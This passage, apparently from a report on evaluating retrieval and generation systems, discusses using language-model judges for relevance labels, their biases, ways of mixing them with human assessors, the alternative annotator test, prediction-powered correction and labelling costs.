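Keeping the evaluation secret makes it harder to copy. In Dietz and colleagues' experiment, access to the list of expected facts helped the system more than access to the judge's prompts, so hiding the list matters more. They recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit systems or outputs without seeing the materials that the judge will use. TREC Auto-Judge works this way.

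Secrecy gives only partial protection because models tend to make similar guesses. Even without seeing the list, Dietz and colleagues' system sometimes wrote the same question as the human assessors. For a report about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it guessed that they would ask how much a court had ordered the manufacturer to pay one plaintiff. Lists drafted by a model are probably easier to guess than lists that people write from scratch. The WaterlooClarke run used a different relevance prompt from UMBRELA's with the same underlying model, and that was close enough.

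### What stronger judges can fix

Better models already make fewer of the errors that come from poor reading. Queries planted in nonsense often misled GPT-4, but GPT-4o largely ignored them. With the short prompt, GPT-4o also judged about as many passages relevant as the assessors did. Models will probably get better at finding the useful part of a long document as well. But a larger model doesn't always agree more closely with human grades. On the 2019 track, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.20, against 0.27 for the smaller 1.5 Flash.

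Self-preference persists in better models. In *Play Favorites*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more of it than its weaker predecessors, and all the 2026 models that Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own answers. A model that gets better at writing answers that meet its own criteria will naturally rate those answers highly.

Circular evaluation would be harmless only if the judge always agreed with the people it replaces, which even another person can't do. In Parry and colleagues' study, the best combination of human labels scored about 0.81 against the original assessors. A system that copied those labels perfectly would therefore score 1 when judged by them, but about 0.81 when judged by the original assessors. A model judge that matched the original assessors as well as those labels did would leave a gap of about the same size.

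## When people must still judge, and how to combine them with models

An evaluator who can't rule out these errors needs people to label some of the texts, though seldom all of them. How much the human labels help depends largely on which texts people read and whether they see the model's label first.

### From all-human to all-machine

Faggioli and colleagues describe eight ways to divide the work, in four groups.

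| Group | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Human judgement | People judge everything without help |
| | People judge everything, with aids such as highlighted keywords |
| AI assistance | People judge from summaries that a model writes |
| | People and models each take the subtasks they are good at |
| Human verification | Two models each give a label, and a person picks the better one |
| | A model gives a label and an explanation, and a person accepts or rejects it |
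| | Several different models act as crowd workers under a person's control |
| Fully automated | A model judges everything |

UMBRELA on its own belongs in the last row. When assessors write nuggets and a model checks whether the answers contain them, each does the subtask it is good at. When assessors edit nuggets drafted by a model, they are verifying the model's initial selection of what matters.

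*Who determines what is relevant?* (2024), a shorter piece by the same researchers, renames the two middle groups "model in the loop" and "human in the loop". It argues that nobody yet understood model judges well enough to let them work without people. It also cites evidence that many crowd workers already use language models for their tasks, so an evaluator who pays for human labels may get a model's labels instead. Gienapp and colleagues guarded against careless work by logging workers' clicks and rejecting any set of 15 pairs that a worker finished in under ten minutes.

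### What happened when people corrected a model's labels

In the 2024 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues had NIST assessors judge retrieved passages in three ways. One group worked entirely by hand. The second didn't see the passages that UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, had marked non-relevant, or its grades for the rest. The third group's passages were filtered the same way, but these assessors saw the grades and could change them. The table compares system rankings by nDCG@20 under each set of human labels with the rankings under UMBRELA's labels.

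| How the assessors worked | Topics | Passages per topic | Tau for whole runs | Average tau for single topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 27 | 332 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Reduced pool, grades hidden | 29 | 188 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Reduced pool, grades shown | 30 | 195 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

The reduced pools cut the reading by about 40%, but rankings from the two assisted methods were no closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's was. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the extra human work brought no obvious benefit.

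The design could have hidden a benefit, because each group of assessors judged different topics. A ranking based on 30 topics will differ somewhat from one based on another 27, even if the same person labels both. A better test would have one assessor edit the model's labels for topics that another assessor had already judged by hand.

The grades may have influenced the assessors who saw them, as the last column shows. Some of the rise is automatic, because UMBRELA and the assessors could no longer disagree about the passages it had removed, and this may explain the increase from 0.553 to 0.616. The further increase to 0.718 came when the assessors could see the grades, although the change of topics may have contributed.

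The assessors lowered 182 passages from the top grade to the one below and raised 75 from "related" to the top grade. For example, UMBRELA had missed the connection between a passage and a query about the social issues that goth rock addressed. If UMBRELA had given that passage a zero, no assessor would have seen it, which is the main risk of letting a model choose what people read.

Dietz calls it the "Rubber-Stamp Effect" when people approve a model's output without really checking it. Someone who sees the model's answer before forming an opinion tends to start from that answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Under time pressure, agreeing is also quicker than objecting. Dietz warns that the errors compound if an evaluator then uses the approved labels to train or calibrate the judge. Her evidence comes from other researchers' experiments and is consistent with the 2024 test of source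 support, in which assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first.

Dietz doesn't recommend leaving people to work alone either. Annotators find it hard to give a long answer a single score, and they tend to change their standards as they go. In her prototype, the human decides first. The expert reads answers in random order, without the systems' names, highlights a passage or types a note, such as "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity," and marks how much the point matters. A model then turns the note into a question about how demand for avocados contributed to crime in Mexico. The tool shows which answers would match the question, so the expert can reword it if it matches too many or too few.

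This order is sensible, but Dietz doesn't test whether the tool produces better lists. Experts who start from the systems' answers may also overlook a fact that every system left out.

Soboroff suggests that a model could check an assessor's judgments for mistakes. He warns against simply asking assessors whether they meant "relevant", because people trust computers too much. When the model and the assessor disagree, an evaluator could instead send the text to a second person who sees neither label.

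### Where a model's labels are not enough

A model's success as a judge in one domain is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. *AltRA-Test* reports that all the text judges tested could replace a person in labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none could do so in either the persuasion or the loneliness dataset. On the loneliness data, human annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90. Replacing one label in three with a model's reduced alpha to 0.61 at best. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise testing a judge separately in each domain.

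The same caution applies to languages. Faggioli and colleagues suggest that models can overcome the shortage of assessors in many languages, but they did not test this. Creanga and Dinu found that in English, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but in Romanian it agreed less often. A developer who checked only the English results would have picked the worse judge for Romanian.

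Calderon and colleagues cite work by Szymanski and colleagues on dietetics and mental health for the claim that models can struggle with tasks that need expert knowledge. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues tested, experts used ten aspects to rate the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. All the model judges could replace an expert in rating sensitivity, but only one or two could on five other aspects, and none could on the remaining four. The judges often failed where the rating required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

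But experts don't necessarily have to label every answer. In the *Judge's Verdict* tests, several models matched trained experts when given a reference answer. Experts may therefore use their time better by writing reference answers or lists of required facts, then labeling a small sample to check that the model applies them properly.

Personal needs are harder, because a judge can agree with most people and still be wrong for some of them. *AltRA-Test* simulates a larger and a smaller group of annotators who want different things. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed as a replacement for a person, even though it didn't represent the smaller group. An evaluator who knows who belongs to which group can fix this by testing the judge within each group, with at least three labels per item from that group. If the purpose of a search is private, as with the dysarthria query, only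 the searcher can supply the label.

Comparing top systems that perform similarly also needs human labels, because UMBRELA's ranking of the 2024 runs agreed with the human assessors' ranking far less among the best 20 runs than across all of them.

It takes many human labels to tell two similar systems apart. Suppose people would accept 60% of system A's answers and 55% of system B's. If the systems answer different queries, an evaluator needs about 750 labels per system to bring the 95% margin of error on the gap down to five points. If they answer the same queries, and people accept only one of the two answers on a quarter of them, about 380 queries are enough. An evaluator who can't collect that many labels should report the two systems as tied.

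The last case where people must still judge is when the model judge is related to the system it scores. Such a judge can give near-perfect scores to systems that people rate much lower, as in Clarke and Dietz's simulation. Only labels from outside the system can reveal that gap, and labels from a related model might share the bias.

### The alternative annotator test, step by step

In most other cases, the evaluator can use Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test to check whether the model judges relevance as well as another person would.

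1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 answers, and the model labels them too.
2. The evaluator leaves one person out. For each answer, the evaluator works out what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person left out.
3. The model gets a point for each answer on which its share is at least as high as the person's. The person gets points by the same rule, so both score on a tie.
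4. The evaluator divides each total by the number of answers and runs a paired t-test to check whether the model's rate is significantly above the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model's labels.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every other person and applies a statistical correction, because running several tests raises the risk of a lucky win.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

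Suppose Ann and Ben mark an answer relevant, Carla marks it not relevant, and the model marks it relevant. If we leave Carla out, the model agrees with both Ann and Ben, while Carla agrees with neither, so only the model scores. If we leave Ann out, she and the model each agree with Ben but not with Carla, so both score.

Now suppose that over 100 answers the model scores 90 points against Carla, and she scores 85 against the model. They tie on 75 answers. With ε at 0.10, the test compares 0.90 with 0.75:

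$$t = \frac{(0.85 - 0.90) - 0.10}{0.5/\sqrt{100}} = -3.0$$

Here 0.5 is the standard deviation of the difference in points per answer. The model clearly wins, with a t of −3.0 and a p-value of about 0.002. Without the allowance, t would be −1.0 and the model would not win.

The allowance can therefore decide whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every one passed above 0.3. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because expert labels cost more. These values give the model the most leeway in expert fields, where its mistakes may do the most harm. They accept that the consequences of mistakes should also affect the choice, and a developer of a medical system has good reason to set ε lower.

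MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with language models, was the closest of the ten datasets tested to judging whole generated answers. It was also the only one on which no model passed with any prompt. On a set of news summaries, no model passed with a plain prompt, but two did when the prompt included four labelled examples.

*AltRA-Test* repeats the exercise with newer models as judges and its own version of the test. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, the pass rate rose to 47%, but choosing the best of several attempts makes a lucky pass more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

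One image dataset had independently established correct labels, so the test's results could be checked against them. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is unreliable when human assessors hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once their alpha fell below 0.1, so *AltRA-Test* recommends a minimum of 0.2. The CrowdRAG-25 workers had an average alpha of 0.19 before the researchers removed the weakest workers. Alpha was also below 0.2 in most of the *AltRA-Test* datasets of preferences between generated outputs. Evaluators who want to replace people on tasks with such low agreement should first write clearer instructions.

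### Correcting a model's labels with a human sample

A model that fails the test can still be useful if the evaluator only wants an average, such as the share of a system's answers that are relevant. The evaluator can use prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. People label a random sample, and the evaluator uses their labels to measure the error in the model's average and subtract it.

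In the earlier table of 100 answers, the assessor accepted 60 and the model 80, so the model was 20 points too generous. Suppose the model also judges 1,000 more answers from the same system, which nobody else reads, and marks 80% of them relevant. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the corrected estimate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j) = 0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$$

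Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers the model labeled relevant among those it judged alone, and *m* is the number of answers judged by both the model and a human. $\hat{Y}_j$ and $Y_j$ are the model's label and the human label for answer *j*, each 1 for relevant and 0 for not relevant.

The estimate is right on average however biased the model is, but it isn't necessarily precise. Its variance has one part from the 1,000 model labels and another from the correction. The model and assessor disagreed on 30 of the 100 answers, so the variance of their difference is 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26. The standard error is then

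$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000} + \frac{0.26}{100}} \approx 0.053$$

The 100 human labels alone also give an estimate of 0.60, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/100), or about 0.049. Adding the 1,000 model labels makes the estimate slightly less precise, because the model disagrees with the assessor so often that its error is harder to measure than relevance itself.

A refinement, known as power tuning, solves this by giving the model less weight:

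$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p} - \bar{\hat{Y}})$$

$\bar{Y}$ and $\bar{\hat{Y}}$ are the human and model averages on the shared sample. A λ of 1 gives the simple correction, and a λ of 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how strongly the human and model labels are correlated, and is about 0.40 here. It lowers the standard error to 0.046, which would take about 113 human labels to reach without the model. The 1,000 model labels therefore add about as much precision as 13 more human labels would.

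*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls that figure of 113 the effective sample size. It depends mainly on the correlation between the model's labels and the human labels, which is 0.36 in this example. The table shows the effective sample size of 100 human labels with a better judge.

| Correlation with human labels | With 1,000 model labels | With unlimited model labels |
|---|---|---|
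| 0.36 | 113 | 115 |
| 0.60 | 149 | 156 |
| 0.80 | 239 | 278 |
| 0.90 | 379 | 526 |

Labelling more answers with a poor judge achieves almost nothing. If we treat GPT-4o's agreement of 0.12 with the CrowdRAG-25 workers as a correlation, 1,000 of its labels would be worth about one extra human label. Consistent leniency doesn't make a judge less useful, because the correction removes it.

The correction is valid only if the evaluator draws the human-labeled sample at random from the answers being scored. Labels for last year's system are little help in estimating the judge's errors on this year's. An evaluator comparing systems must also correct each system's score separately. If the judge overrates system A by 5 points and system B by 20, subtracting the average of 12.5 from both leaves the gap between them wrong by 15 points. The method corrects only averages, so the evaluator still won't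 know which of the 1,000 answers the model misjudged.

Some answers can have a higher chance of being sampled than others. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* covers methods that send people more of the answers the model is unsure about, or that account for the cost of each kind of label. The evaluator then has to give less weight to the answers that were more likely to be chosen. The small judges that Yu and colleagues tested were very confident even when they were wrong, so their uncertainty would have been a poor guide to which answers people should label. Disagreement between unrelated judges may be a better guide.

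*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes determine which two models people compare next. Most earlier versions assume that votes don't affect which pairs are chosen. Without that assumption, evaluators can focus human effort on the pairs whose order is still undecided.

### What the labels cost

In CrowdRAG-25, the human judging study cost $3,672.54 and GPT-4o's judgements cost $44.70. The difference per judgement is smaller, because people made 47,320 judgements and GPT-4o made 10,556. Each human judgement cost about 7.8 cents, including pilot studies, platform fees and tax, which is about 18 times the 0.4 cents for each GPT-4o judgement. Gienapp and colleagues needed five workers for each final label, so each human label cost about 39 cents.

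A fair cost comparison also depends on how many human judgements the model labels replace. At these prices, the 1,000 model labels in the example would cost $4.23, while the 13 single human judgements they replace would cost about $1, so the evaluator would do better to buy a few more human judgements. If the model's correlation with people were 0.8, the same $4.23 would replace 139 human judgements, worth nearly $11. The saving would be much larger with expert assessors, whose time costs more.

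Soboroff describes six contractors working for two to four weeks at NIST, which amounts to 12 to 24 person-weeks, or 480 to 960 hours at 40 hours a week. At about $21 an hour, the rate implied by the TREC-8 figures, that would cost $10,000 to $20,000, and current wages are surely higher. If judging time is proportional to the number of passages, UMBRELA's reduced pools would save 5 to 10 of those person-weeks. By comparison, Faggioli and colleagues spent $111.90 to have GPT-3.5 relabel a whole track.

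People must still label some answers to choose a model judge's prompt and check its judgments. This work hardly grows with the number of answers, so model judges save the most work in large or frequently repeated evaluations.

### Deciding how many human labels to buy

The evidence suggests the following order of work.

1. Decide what the result is for. Rejecting clearly weak systems takes few human labels. Choosing between two good systems takes hundreds, and a decision about one particular answer needs a person to read that answer.

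2. Check whether the judge is related to any of the systems, or whether only the user can know what a good answer is. If so, plan to base the final result on human labels, and use the model only during development.

3. Run a pilot. Draw about 100 answers at random from all the systems, and have three people who know the subject and language label them without seeing the model's verdicts. At CrowdRAG-25 prices, the 300 labels would cost about $23, though experts would cost far more. If alpha is below 0.2, improve the instructions or write a list of required facts, then repeat the pilot before buying more labels.

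4. Test the model on the pilot answers with the alternative annotator test, fixing ε beforehand. Choose the prompt on other answers, so that the test is a fair one. If there are several domains or languages, run a pilot in each.

5. Calculate how many labels the final estimate needs. If *p* is the expected share of relevant answers, *SE* the standard error wanted and *r* the correlation between model and human labels in the pilot, the number of human labels for each system is roughly

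$$m \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{SE^2}\,(1 - r^2)$$

This assumes that the model labels many more answers than people do. To estimate a *p* of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.03, people would need to label about 267 answers without a model, 233 with the judge in the example, and 96 with a judge whose correlation was 0.8.

6. Spend the first labels on a random sample from each system, using the same queries for all of them. Spend the rest on the systems that are still too close to separate, and on answers where unrelated judges disagree. Record each answer's chance of selection so that the weights can be corrected.

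7. Keep part of the budget for later. A new judge, prompt or system can change the size and direction of the errors, so each change calls for a fresh random sample of human labels.
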